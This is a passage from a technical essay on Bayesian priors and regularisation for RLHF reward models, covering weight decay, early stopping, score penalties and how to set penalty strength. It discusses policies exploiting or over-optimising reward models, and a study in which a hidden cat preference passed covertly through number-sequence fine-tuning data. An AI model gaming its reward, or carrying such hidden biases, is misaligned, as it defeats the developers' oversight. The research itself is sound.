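where Fⱼ is the average squared gradient of the pretraining loss for weight j. A large Fⱼ means that moving the weight would harm the model's predictions of ordinary text. This is close to textbook Bayesian practice, in which the posterior from one data set becomes the prior for the next. If the approximation were accurate, the amounts of data in the two stages would determine λ. In practice researchers tune it, here over values from 1,000 to 40,000. The more detailed prior isn't always better for the new task either. In the 2018 experiments on image networks, adding these factors to L2-SP did not improve accuracy.

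For the layers a reward model inherits from the language model, the prior should be centred on their pretrained values. For the head, zero is a better centre, because the head's starting values are usually random. The prior on LoRA adapters should also be centred on zero, because a model whose adapters are zero is the pretrained model. Ordinary weight decay on the adapters therefore already pulls the model towards its pretrained weights.

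Small changes to the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love cats, had it write 25,800 sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them. The copy named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Squared and absolute penalties on larger adapters also strengthened the transfer. When they trained models directly on selected preference pairs, a stronger KL penalty likewise passed on more of the hidden bias. They suspect that the simplest way to fit such data is to adopt the preference behind them. They picked the learning rates that transferred the bias most strongly, so ordinary training may show less of it, and they did not test reward models. But a developer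 who chooses a prior centred on the pretrained weights to keep behaviour unchanged on unrelated prompts may not get that result.

### Stopping early as a prior

Training that starts at w₀ and stops before it converges also stays near w₀. For linear regression we can work out how near. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error covers, after t steps in a direction with singular value d, a fraction

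1 − (1 − ηd²)^t

of the distance from w₀ to the least-squares solution. Ridge centred on w₀ covers d²/(d² + λ). The two are nearly equal in badly measured directions if λ = 1/(ηt), so a longer run corresponds to a wider prior. For the heaters, 100 steps from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 match λ = 0.1. Early stopping then keeps all of the least-squares estimate along the sum of the weights and 2.4% along the difference, and ridge keeps 98% and 2.3%.

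Reward models commonly train for a single pass, in small batches whose loss the software averages. If each batch has B observations and training makes E passes, the same calculation gives

λ ≈ B/(ηE)

for a penalty added to the summed squared error. The number of observations cancels out. A single pass with a fixed learning rate and batch size therefore behaves like a prior fixed in advance, whose influence fades as data accumulate. A second pass doubles the implied prior variance. This calculation ignores the randomness of the batches and holds for plain gradient descent on a linear model. Adam moves badly measured directions much faster than plain gradient descent would, so for real reward models the formula is only an analogy.

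Evidence on the best number of training passes is mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Bradley–Terry reward models overfitted after more than one pass. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two passes, and found that accuracy had not fallen much after five. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mentions several groups that got strong results with two or more. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring accuracy, which does not detect overconfidence.

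Early stopping doesn't make an explicit penalty redundant. The 2018 experiments found L2-SP useful even in combination with it.

### Tests of weight decay on reward models

Weight decay varies ten-thousandfold across published reward models. It is 0.1 in *RED* (2024), 0.01 in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 0.001 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and 0.00001 in *Tiny Reward Models* (2025). The developers seem to have put their effort into other settings. *Tiny Reward Models*, for instance, searched over learning rates, adapter sizes, the number of frozen layers and the wording of the instruction, all with the same decay.

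No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of weight decay on a language-model reward model trained in full. In the closest one, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed the squared penalty from their reward networks and kept only dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They tested this on simulated robots with 700 comparisons and on Atari games with 5,500. They published the results as learning curves and discussed several other variants but not this one. The comparisons also came from the true reward, not people, so the labels contained none of the disagreement that a prior is supposed to temper.

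*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) tuned weight decay, but on a small set of weights that combine rule-based features into a reward. This setup is close to the linear case. The paper used a weight decay of 0.05, the largest value that did not raise the error rate on the test set. This suggests that such a model can tolerate a penalty, but does not show that the penalty helps.

When the whole network is trained, the usual weight decay settings may be too weak for a test to detect any effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.001, with which AdamW would shrink the weights by 0.01% over 10,000 steps. *RED* uses a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of up to 0.00002, which would shrink them by at most 2% over the same number of steps, and normalisation would cancel part of that. Whatever prior these reward models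 have comes almost entirely from the pretrained weights, the learning rate and the number of passes.

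## Can the penalty be placed on the scores instead of the weights?

Developers can penalise the scores directly, which avoids several problems with penalties on weights. A score gap has a definite meaning in the Bradley–Terry model, which the size of a network's weights often lacks. If every response has its own score, a squared penalty on the scores gives exactly the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. For a network, the Bayesian interpretation is looser, and some methods called priors are not priors. The most detailed experiments with a score penalty date from 2025, and it is unclear which penalty they used.

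### From a prior on weights to a prior on scores

A prior over functions assigns probabilities to the scores that a model could give to all possible responses, without mentioning weights. A linear reward head already has one. If its weights have independent Gaussian priors with scale τ, the scores of any set of responses are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Two responses with hidden states h and h′ have scores with covariance

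τ²(h·h′)

The correlation is therefore the cosine of the angle between the hidden states. If it is 0.95, we also learn about one response from a comparison that involves the other.

We can also choose the prior on scores directly. The simplest option makes all the scores independent, each Gaussian with mean zero and scale τ. The quantity to minimise is then the summed Bradley–Terry loss plus

(1/2τ²) Σ r²

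where the sum runs over the responses. This is the kind of penalty for which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that scores follow the Borda count. With τ = 1 and a single comparison between two responses, it gives the chosen one a lead of 0.67, or a 66% chance of winning again.

In a network, this penalty depends only on the scores, so how we parametrise the weights doesn't affect it. In the two-factor network, a penalty on the factors a and v acted like the LASSO. If we penalise their product instead, minimising (z − av)² + λ(av)² gives av = z/(1 + λ), which is ordinary ridge. Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer doesn't reduce the penalty, because it leaves the scores unchanged.

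The Bayesian reading holds only loosely for a network. The fit is the most probable set of training scores among those the network can produce, under a prior that treats a response and its close paraphrase as unrelated. Any similarity between their scores has to come from the network. The penalty also applies only to responses in the training data, so it limits rewards for new responses only indirectly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once policy training changes the responses.

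### Why a penalty on the head misses the growth

Penalising the reward head's weights does not have the same effect as penalising the scores, even though the head produces them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed why in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. A score is the length of the head's weight vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between them. Developers usually initialise the weight vector randomly with a length of about 1. In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, each trained with four random seeds, the length was still within about 2% of 1 after training.

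The gradient explains this. If h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and Δ is the chosen response's lead in score, each pair moves the head in proportion to

σ(−Δ)(h_c − h_r)

The head hardly moves early in training because the two hidden states are nearly the same. Later the hidden states differ a lot, but the head still hardly moves because the model already predicts most choices correctly and σ(−Δ) is small.

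The layers below the head widen the score gap instead. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew throughout training, and that some pairs ended up much further apart than others. Suppose that distance rises from 5 to 20 while the head and the angle stay the same. The score gap quadruples, but a squared penalty on the head doesn't change. Even a strong penalty on the head might achieve little, because the network can halve the head's weights and double the differences between hidden states.

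Hong and colleagues blame over-optimisation mainly on the spread in the lengths of hidden states, but direction looks more important in their own plots. For Llama-3.2-3B, the plotted lengths range only from about 91 to 93, and a 2% change in length changes a score by only 2%. The growing distance between chosen and rejected responses must therefore come mostly from hidden states that point in different directions.

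### A loss and a gradient that disagree

To restrain the scores, Hong and colleagues add a term that they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. For a batch of B pairs, and therefore 2B responses, they print it as

λ[(1/2B) Σ r]²

added to the averaged Bradley–Terry loss. This is the square of the batch's mean score. If one response in a pair scores 10 and the other −10, they cancel, however far apart they are. Minimising this term mostly fixes the constant that choices leave undetermined. Small random batches add a mild pull on the average score of each pair, but the gap within a pair always cancels.

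The gradient that they print belongs to a different penalty. It pushes each response's hidden state in proportion to that response's own score, which is what happens with

λ(1/2B) Σ r²

or λ times the mean squared score. This penalty does shrink gaps. Under the printed loss, every response in a batch would get the same push, whatever its score. Hong and colleagues say in the published abstract that the method centres each batch's sum *and* constrains unusually large scores, so the description doesn't settle which formula they ran.

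*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, uses a third version of the penalty. It adds the two scores in each pair, squares the sum and averages the squares over the pairs. The table compares the three penalties, before multiplication by λ, on batches of two pairs.

| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Squared batch mean | Mean squared score | Mean squared pair sum |
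|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, −10) and (10, −10) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| (6, 4) and (−4, −6) | 0 | 26 | 100 |
| (6, 4) and (6, 4) | 25 | 26 | 100 |

Only the mean squared score changes when the gaps grow from 2 to 20. It is also the only one of the three that matches the Gaussian prior on individual scores. Multiplying Hong and colleagues' averaged loss by B gives a prior variance of 1/λ, so their largest setting, λ = 0.01, gives each score a prior standard deviation of τ = 10. The prior standard deviation of a score gap is then 14, while the agreement among InstructGPT's labellers suggested about 2.4. After a single comparison, the chosen response would lead by 3.9 points, which implies a 98% chance of being chosen again. Even if the gradient formula is correct, this prior is so wide that it barely limits the effect of one comparison.

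Penalising the squared batch mean of the scores amounts to placing a Gaussian prior on the average score and a flat prior on everything else. This equivalence is exact when a single batch contains all the data. The prior contains no information about which responses are better or by how much.

Zhang and colleagues' version likewise puts a Gaussian prior on each pair's sum and a flat one on its gap. This prior can conflict with the data when a response belongs to more than one pair. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. If both pairs sum to zero, A and C must have the same score, even though A should score well above C. When Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.1, performance generally fell, and they left the penalty out of their final model. This is evidence against forcing every pair to sum to zero, but weaker evidence against shrinking individual scores, which they did not test.

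### Four tests and two rounds of policy training

Whichever formula they used, Hong and colleagues tested the resulting models more thoroughly than most. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement, so they could label as many responses as they liked. They trained on 51,200 examples with responses from 17 language models. They then measured agreement with ArmoRM in four situations:

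- familiar prompts, with new responses from the same 17 models
- new prompts, with responses from the same models
- familiar prompts, with responses from four other models
- new prompts and the four other models together.

For the last three, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. (This τ is not the prior scale.) On new prompts, one ordinary reward model's correlation with ArmoRM fell from 0.705 for responses from familiar models to 0.587 for responses from the four unfamiliar ones.

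The penalised models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four situations, and their advantage grew with model size. A loss designed to push scores further apart was consistently less accurate than the standard one. Dividing each pair's scores by √(r_c² + r_r²), where r_c and r_r are the chosen and rejected scores, also did worse in every test. That division caps the gap at √2, so the model can never give a choice a probability above about 80%, and multiplying both scores by ten does not change the probability. This result suggests that the scale of the scores should not be removed entirely.

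ArmoRM's labels contain none of the disagreement found among people. These tests therefore show whether a penalty helps a model generalise to new text, but not whether it reduces the influence of noisy choices, as a prior should.

Hong and colleagues next trained a policy against each kind of reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both policies kept improving on the score they were trained on. ArmoRM's score stalled in the second half of training for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising for the one trained with the penalised model.

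For a more realistic test, they used Llama-3.1-8B and a data set of about 80,000 preference pairs, and evaluated the reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. In easy cases the better response also has the more attractive style, in normal cases the styles match, and in hard cases the worse response has the more attractive style.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
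|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The first row is a model that another group, Skywork, had released, not a matched run without the penalty, but the three penalised runs show the same trend among themselves. Hong and colleagues interpret the trend as a better grasp of subtle differences. That alone should also have raised accuracy when the styles matched, but accuracy fell slightly there. A simpler explanation is that the penalised models rely less on style, which helps when style points to the wrong answer and hurts when it points to the right one. Shrinking every score by the same factor would have left all these accuracies unchanged, so the penalty must have altered which features the model uses.

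That trade-off may still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite RM-Bench, which found that accuracy on hard cases best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy cases barely predicts it. A policy can easily learn an attractive style during training, so it can exploit a reward model that overvalues style.

For the final policy they chose λ = 0.001. Its responses were 39% shorter than those of the policy trained on Skywork's model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with those of a reference model and corrects for length, it won 9.02% of the time, while the Skywork policy won 8.41%. This is the 7% relative increase reported in the abstract. The difference is only 0.6 percentage points, and the sampling error on the benchmark's 805 questions is about one point, so the result isn't clear evidence of better quality.

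### Starting from a reward that already exists

The priors so far pull scores towards zero, which expresses no opinion about any response. A developer may know more than that. *Residual reward models* use a rough reward that exists before training, r₀, and learn only a correction to it, u:

r = r₀ + u

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) derives this as a MAP estimate for simulated robots. The likelihood is Bradley–Terry and the prior is a Gaussian over rewards centred on r₀, so the penalty is the squared size of u, and the Bayesian reading is exact. The penalty shrinks scores towards r₀, just as centring ridge on the heaters' labels shrank weights towards those labels.

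In training, Cao and colleagues drop the squared penalty and instead pass the correction through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Corrections within that range are not penalised and larger ones are impossible, so the matching prior is flat between r₀ − 1 and r₀ + 1 and zero elsewhere.

The change matters when r₀ is badly wrong. Suppose r₀ rates one action 3 points above another. The correction can lower the first by at most 1 and raise the second by at most 1, so the first stays ahead no matter how many people choose the second. Under a Gaussian prior, enough choices would reverse the order. Cao and colleagues reduce the risk by rescaling r₀ to a standard deviation of 1. If its values were Gaussian, about 84% of the gaps between two random actions would then be below 2, and the correction could reverse them. This may be why the method copes, as they report, even with starting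 rewards whose meaning they had reversed.

The starting reward r₀ came from one of three sources: a handwritten formula based on distances, a program written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. On eight tasks, each with ten random seeds, all three versions beat the same training method without a starting reward. On a task where a robot arm had to press a button, fine-tuning the reward learned from demonstrations reached a success rate of only 20%, while keeping it fixed and learning a correction reached 100%. The baseline without r₀ had less information about the task, so these results show the value of a good centre for the prior more than that of any particular shape.

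### A "prior" that depends on who won

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, bring an existing reward into a different kind of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the choices themselves. It treats

r = κ log(π/π₀)

as the score of a response, where π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the policy and under its starting model, and κ is the KL coefficient. It then minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. One side effect is that the policy often makes *both* responses less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

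MaPPO takes the gap g between the two responses according to an existing reward model, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and changes the loss to

−log σ(r_c − g·r_r)

In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, both responses solve a simple arithmetic problem correctly, and the reward model gives them scores of 0.95 and 0.91. The gap is 0.04, so the rejected response's score counts only 4% as much as usual. With a gap of 1, the loss is the same as in DPO.

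Lan and colleagues present this as a MAP estimate. The factor that turns the Bradley–Terry likelihood into their loss is

(e^(r_c) + e^(r_r)) / (e^(r_c) + e^(g·r_r))

and they call it the prior. It fails the basic requirement for one, because r_c and r_r refer to the chosen and rejected responses, so nobody can write the factor down before seeing the choice. When g is below 1, it also grows without limit as the rejected response's score rises, so it can't be scaled into a probability distribution. In their main experiments the same reward model supplies g and also picks the winner and loser from eight responses, which means that the "prior" and the data come from one source.

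MaPPO also behaves unlike a prior. If the reward model rates two responses equally, a Gaussian prior centred on that rating would keep their scores close together. MaPPO with g = 0 ignores the rejected response and keeps raising the log-probability of the chosen one. In the arithmetic example, DPO widened the gap between the two log-probabilities from 29 to 322, and MaPPO widened it to 311. The chosen response's log-probability fell from −14 to −122 under DPO but rose to −10 under MaPPO.

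That is a useful result even without a Bayesian justification. Among held-out pairs with a gap of at most 0.1, DPO made both responses less probable 76% of the time, compared with 23% for MaPPO. MaPPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, from 45.5% to 59.2%. Human raters preferred MaPPO's response to DPO's for 59% of 1,000 prompts, though GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred it only 53% of the time. An older method, RPO, trains the policy's score gap to match the reward model's gap, which is closer to what a real prior would do, but it reached only 46.2% on Arena-Hard. MaPPO's gains therefore seem to come from keeping the chosen response from becoming less probable, not from shrinking the gap towards a prior belief.

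### Penalties on the hidden states

Before Hong and colleagues turned to the scores, others had tried to restrain the hidden states that produce them. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, were concerned that a randomly initialised reward head distorts what the language model learned in pretraining. They kept the original word-predicting layer beside the new head and trained both on the same hidden states:

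(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

In the most reliable version, the second term falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text as well as scoring it.

Yang and colleagues derived the extra term from a contest between the reward model and a policy optimised for high scores, then relaxed the derivation to allow two separate heads. The derivation doesn't use a prior. If the term were the ordinary log-likelihood of the text, we could treat it as a second data set that informs the shared weights, much as pretraining does. But they apply an additional logistic function to the log-probability, so this interpretation is only approximate.

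The method helped most on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 training pairs and a two-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 400,000 pairs the gains were smaller, at 1.1 and 6.4 points, just as the effect of a prior shrinks with more data. Freezing the hidden states gave the worst results on both test sets, so training does need to change them.

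More recent work changes how much each pair counts. In the gradient for the reward head, the distance between a pair's two hidden states multiplies the prediction error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that a pair of nearly identical programs, one with a fatal bug, therefore has little influence on training even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal paired with a harmful answer has a large influence because the texts differ so much. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's own distance, so a pair at half the average distance counts double. They report gains of more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models.

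NormBT can't be read as a Bayesian penalty, because it changes how much the evidence counts and leaves the prior unchanged. It also reverses part of the linear analysis. With fixed features, a large difference between two responses does carry more information, just as the householder learned far more from the meter readings about the sum of the heaters' weights than about their difference. But in a network that is still learning its features, a small distance may only mean that the model hasn't yet learned to tell the two responses apart.

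## How should the strength of the penalty be chosen?

Most analysts choose λ after seeing the data, although a prior is supposed to describe what they believed beforehand. They either test several values on held-out data or look for the prior scale that makes the data most probable. Both methods can work well and sometimes give the same λ as a correct prior. The L1 penalty is harder to reconcile with a fixed belief, because the strength that gives the smallest errors falls more slowly with sample size than the strength implied by any fixed Laplace prior. For reward models, held-out comparisons also provide little information about the responses that a policy will write later.

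### Three ways to set λ

An analyst who can state the noise σ and the prior scale τ can calculate λ from them. For the heaters, σ = 0.2 and τ = 1 give a ridge penalty of λ = σ²/τ² = 0.04.

Cross-validation picks the λ that best predicts data left out of the fit. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest with several values of λ, and measures the error of each fit on the part set aside. The analyst then repeats this with other parts. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single observation.

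Empirical Bayes uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

p(y|τ) = ∫ p(y|w) p(w|τ) dw

The analyst picks the prior standard deviation τ that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the weights. A very narrow prior gives very little probability to weights large enough to explain the data, and a very wide one puts most of its probability on weights that fit badly. With orthonormal predictors and noise variance σ², each least-squares estimate z has variance τ² + σ², so the best τ² is the average of z² minus σ², or zero if that is negative. If σ² = 1 and z² averages 3, then τ² = 2 and the ridge penalty λ = σ²/τ² is 0.5.

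The three methods disagree about the heaters:

| Method | λ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stated prior, τ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.90 and 1.17 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.019 | 0.80 and 1.28 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0 | −1 and 3 |

Two readings are too few to choose λ reliably, and cross-validation fails badly here. It fits one day's reading at a time, which isn't enough to separate the heaters' effects. Even with a tiny λ, each fit gives the heaters similar weights, and these predict the other day well. The absurd weights appear only in a fit to both readings, which cross-validation never tests.

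The marginal likelihood is a form of cross-validation. For two readings, it equals the probability of Monday's reading times the probability of Tuesday's given Monday's, so it measures how well the model predicts each reading from the ones before. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved more generally that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every size of held-out set and every way of choosing it, provided each prediction is scored by the log of the probability that the posterior gave to the held-out data. Some of those predictions use little or no data and depend almost entirely on the prior, so the marginal likelihood can be very sensitive to the prior. Fong and Holmes suggest counting only the predictions made after an initial training phase.

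### What remains of the prior

Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, describe using the marginal likelihood to set a prior as common but questionable. The weights are fixed, unknown numbers, so there is no true prior to estimate from the data. They instead treat the method as a convenient way to approximate a genuine posterior. As data accumulate, the estimated prior scale approaches the value that gives the true weights the highest prior density. For ridge, this value of τ² is the average of the squared true weights. The result therefore approximates the posterior of someone who chose the same family of priors and happened to pick that scale in advance.

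The method behaves strangely when some true weights are zero, because the prior density at zero grows without limit as τ shrinks. Suppose each weight has its own prior scale, and let z be its least-squares estimate and σ² the noise variance. The estimate of τ² is then z² − σ², or zero if that is negative. Ridge multiplies z by 1 − σ²/z² in the first case and sets the weight to zero in the second. With a noise variance of 1, a least-squares estimate of 3 becomes 2.67 and one of 0.4 becomes exactly zero. The analyst has in effect used the 0.4 to choose a prior under which that weight was certain to be zero. Ridge with a fixed prior never shrinks a nonzero estimate to exactly zero.

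*Bayesian L½ regression* (2021) warns that a shared scale can collapse too when the weights are extremely sparse. Suppose one of 100 weights is 3 and the rest are zero, and each has a single reading with a noise variance of 1. In more than a quarter of such data sets, the squared readings z² average less than 1. Empirical Bayes then estimates the shared scale τ as zero and sets every weight to zero, including the one whose true value is 3.

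Cross-validation requires no prior, but it can lead to the same λ as a correct prior would. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) consider ridge regression with an averaged loss, where every weight has prior variance τ². Expected prediction error is lowest at λ = σ²/(nτ²), which is the Bayesian value. With enough data, cross-validation should choose a λ close to this value.

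The data can also help choose the shape of the prior. In *Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, Griffin and Hoff (2018) use the kurtosis of the estimated weights to test whether a Laplace prior is suitable. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace. If the kurtosis of the estimated weights is too far from what a Laplace prior would produce, they reject the LASSO and estimate a better exponent for the penalty. The test needs many observations and many weights to detect a wrong prior.

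### A prior for the prior scale

A hierarchical model gives the prior scale its own prior, called a hyperprior, and averages over the scale's possible values. Park and Casella tried both this and empirical Bayes in their Bayesian lasso. They parametrise the Laplace prior by the unitless ratio σ/b and treat the prior as a Gaussian with a separate random variance for each weight. A sampler then draws the weights, their variances and the noise variance in turn.

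For empirical Bayes, they run the sampler with a trial value of the ratio, replace that value with

√(2p / Σⱼ vⱼ)

and repeat until it settles. Here p is the number of predictors and vⱼ is the average sampled variance of weight j, relative to the noise variance. On a data set with 442 diabetes patients and ten predictors, the ratio settled at 0.237, with a 95% interval from 0.125 to 0.430. In the hierarchical version, the sampler draws the ratio along with everything else. Its median was 0.279, its interval ran from 0.139 to 0.486, and the weights were practically the same.

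Using a hierarchical model still means choosing a hyperprior. Park and Casella set the mean of their hyperprior on the squared ratio at about ten times the empirical Bayes estimate, so even the hyperprior depended on the data. *Scalable Bayesian regression in high dimensions with multiple data sources* (2017) similarly gives λ a prior whose mean is the cross-validated value. With enough data, the choice between hierarchical and empirical Bayes may matter little. In *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, Rousseau and Szabo (2015) proved that, under general conditions, the two posteriors converge to the truth at the same rate. With less data, the hierarchical model has the advantage that its error bars include the uncertainty about λ.

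Park and Casella caution against using their estimates of λ directly in the ordinary LASSO. Castillo and colleagues showed that a λ large enough to give a sparse peak makes the rest of the posterior inaccurate, so the peak and the full posterior need different strengths. On the diabetes data, the λ chosen for the LASSO by leave-one-out cross-validation was poorly defined. Park and Casella suggest choosing the λ at which the absolute values of the LASSO's weights have the same sum as those of the Bayesian estimates.

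### 1/n or 1/√n?

For ridge, the Bayesian strength and the strength with the lowest expected error both fall as 1/n when the penalty joins an averaged loss. For the L1 penalty they differ. With the averaged Bradley–Terry loss, a Laplace prior of scale b gives

λ′ = 1/(nb)

but the error bounds that Yao and colleagues proved for sparse rewards require a strength proportional to 1/√n. When they trained only the reward head, they used 0.5/√n. Setting the two expressions equal gives b = 2/√n, so the implied prior becomes narrower as data arrive. The last row of the table extends their rule to the full rm-static data set.

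| Comparisons | 0.5/√n | Implied b | Strength if b stayed at 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| 3,200 | 0.0088 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| 76,300 | 0.0018 | 0.0072 | 0.00019 |

The slower rate is needed to keep out features that don't matter. By chance, the chosen responses will have slightly more or less of such a feature than the rejected ones. This gives the averaged loss a slope at zero weight, with a size typically proportional to 1/√n. The L1 penalty holds the weight at zero only if λ′ is larger than the size of that slope. A penalty that falls as 1/n eventually becomes too small, and irrelevant features enter the model.

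The one-weight LASSO example has the same problem. With a noise variance of 1 and b = 0.71, the LASSO shifts the estimate by 1.41, or 1.41 standard deviations of the noise. With 100 times as much data, the noise falls tenfold but the shift falls a hundredfold, so the shift is only 0.14 standard deviations of the new noise. The middle column of the next table gives the chance that the LASSO sets a truly irrelevant weight to zero. The last column gives the chance that a fixed spike-and-slab prior, with half its probability at zero and the rest in a Gaussian of variance 1, makes zero more likely than not.

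| Amount of data | LASSO, fixed Laplace prior | Fixed spike-and-slab prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 84% | 76% |
| 10× | 35% | 90% |
| 100× | 11% | 97% |

No belief about the weights can justify the 1/√n rule. Suppose a developer has a Laplace prior with b = 0.071, collects 800 comparisons and later adds 2,400 more. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data come in one batch or two, so b should still be 0.071, but the 1/√n rule halves it. The spike-and-slab column suggests that the Laplace prior is at fault, not Bayesian reasoning. Someone who believes that many weights are exactly zero can put that belief in the prior, and the threshold then falls at nearly the right rate by itself. Castillo and colleagues proved that in such a prior, the Laplace scale for the nonzero weights can stay constant.

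The theory supports the 1/√n rate in Yao and colleagues' rule but not the factor of 0.5. For 2,048 features, 95% confidence and a noise scale of 1, the formula in their theorem for the faster error rate gives a strength between 7/√n and 14/√n, depending on how large the score gaps can be. They acknowledge that the best strength in practice is unclear. In a search on simulated data with 100 features, the best strength fell roughly as 1/√n.

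### What developers of reward models do

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty during training. They fitted several reward networks, each to its own random resample of the comparisons, and held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, to validate each one. They adjusted the squared penalty so that the validation loss stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss. A larger gap suggests overfitting, which a stronger penalty would reduce, while a smaller one suggests that the network could fit the data more closely.

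This rule controls the ratio of validation loss to training loss rather than minimising validation loss. A network with a training loss of 0.50 and a validation loss of 0.60 passes, with a ratio of 1.2, while one with losses of 0.30 and 0.55 fails, with a ratio of 1.8, even though it predicts new choices better. The rule was practical because comparisons kept arriving while the policy trained, and a penalty strength that suited the first hundred comparisons could be wrong for the first thousand. But it made the implied prior depend on the data throughout training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used adaptive regularisation again for a few thousand pairs of clips, together with noise on the inputs and a squared penalty on the network's output.

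As of September 2026, according to Lambert, developers usually rely on a single pass through the data instead of a penalty, so they have no strength to choose. Researchers who do add a penalty tend to try several strengths and compare the results, as Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues did in 2025. None of the three papers reports deriving the strength from a stated prior or from the marginal likelihood.

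Empirical Bayes could be used for a reward head with fixed features. The integral has no exact formula because the likelihood contains a logistic function, but a Laplace approximation estimates it by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature. *Combined shrinkage of fixed and random effects in linear mixed models* (2026) uses this approximation to set priors for a different kind of model, then reports the MAP estimate.

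However, preference data may contain little information about the prior scale τ. Suppose every pair has its own score gap, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and one person compares each pair. By symmetry, each choice has a marginal probability of 50% whatever τ is, so the marginal likelihood is flat. The data are informative about τ only if pairs share features or if several people judge the same pair. The earlier estimate that score gaps have a standard deviation of about 2.4 used the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers, so it was a simple form of empirical Bayes.

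### Held-out pairs and future responses

A policy in training writes responses unlike those in the held-out comparisons. Patil and colleagues studied how this kind of change affects ridge regression and found that if all the weights have the same prior variance, the best λ is the same whatever the test inputs are. They point out that this also follows from a Bayesian argument. Under a correct Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is the best estimate of every weighted sum of the weights, so it doesn't matter which sums appear in the test.

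Patil and colleagues consider equal variances unrealistic. For fixed true weights, they show that the best λ generally depends on the test inputs. It can be negative when there are more weights than observations, because the lack of data already shrinks the estimate and a negative penalty undoes some of that. In one experiment, they used ridge to predict the digit in a handwritten image. The best λ was 1.03 when the test images resembled the training images. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the 4s from the test set, to zero when they also removed the 3s, and to −0.48 when they removed the 2s as well.

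The broken heater shows how validation can miss such a problem. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gave the two heaters weights of 0.95 and 1.05 when the true values were 0 and 2. On held-out days when both heaters run for about an hour, the model's predictions would be almost exactly right. If the first heater then runs alone for ten hours, the model predicts 9.5 kilowatt-hours and the house uses none. A policy can likewise move towards responses whose scores depend on combinations of features that the comparisons barely measured.

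When a policy is trained against the reward model, there is also no fixed test set for choosing λ. Changing λ changes the reward model, and so changes which responses score highly and what the policy learns to write. Lambert notes in lecture slides on over-optimisation that training and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different portions of the data. A gap between them can reveal overfitting, but a policy may exploit a reward model that has no such gap.

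One remedy is to choose held-out data that differ from the training data in the way the policy's responses will. Developers can reserve all the responses from certain language models, as Hong and colleagues did, or use a test such as RM-Bench, in which the better response can have the less appealing style. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's responses. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, so their validation data followed the policy with some delay. They found that this kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Developers can also train a policy or run best-of-n sampling with each candidate λ and have people judge the results. This is the most direct measure of what they care about, but it takes far more work than computing a validation loss.

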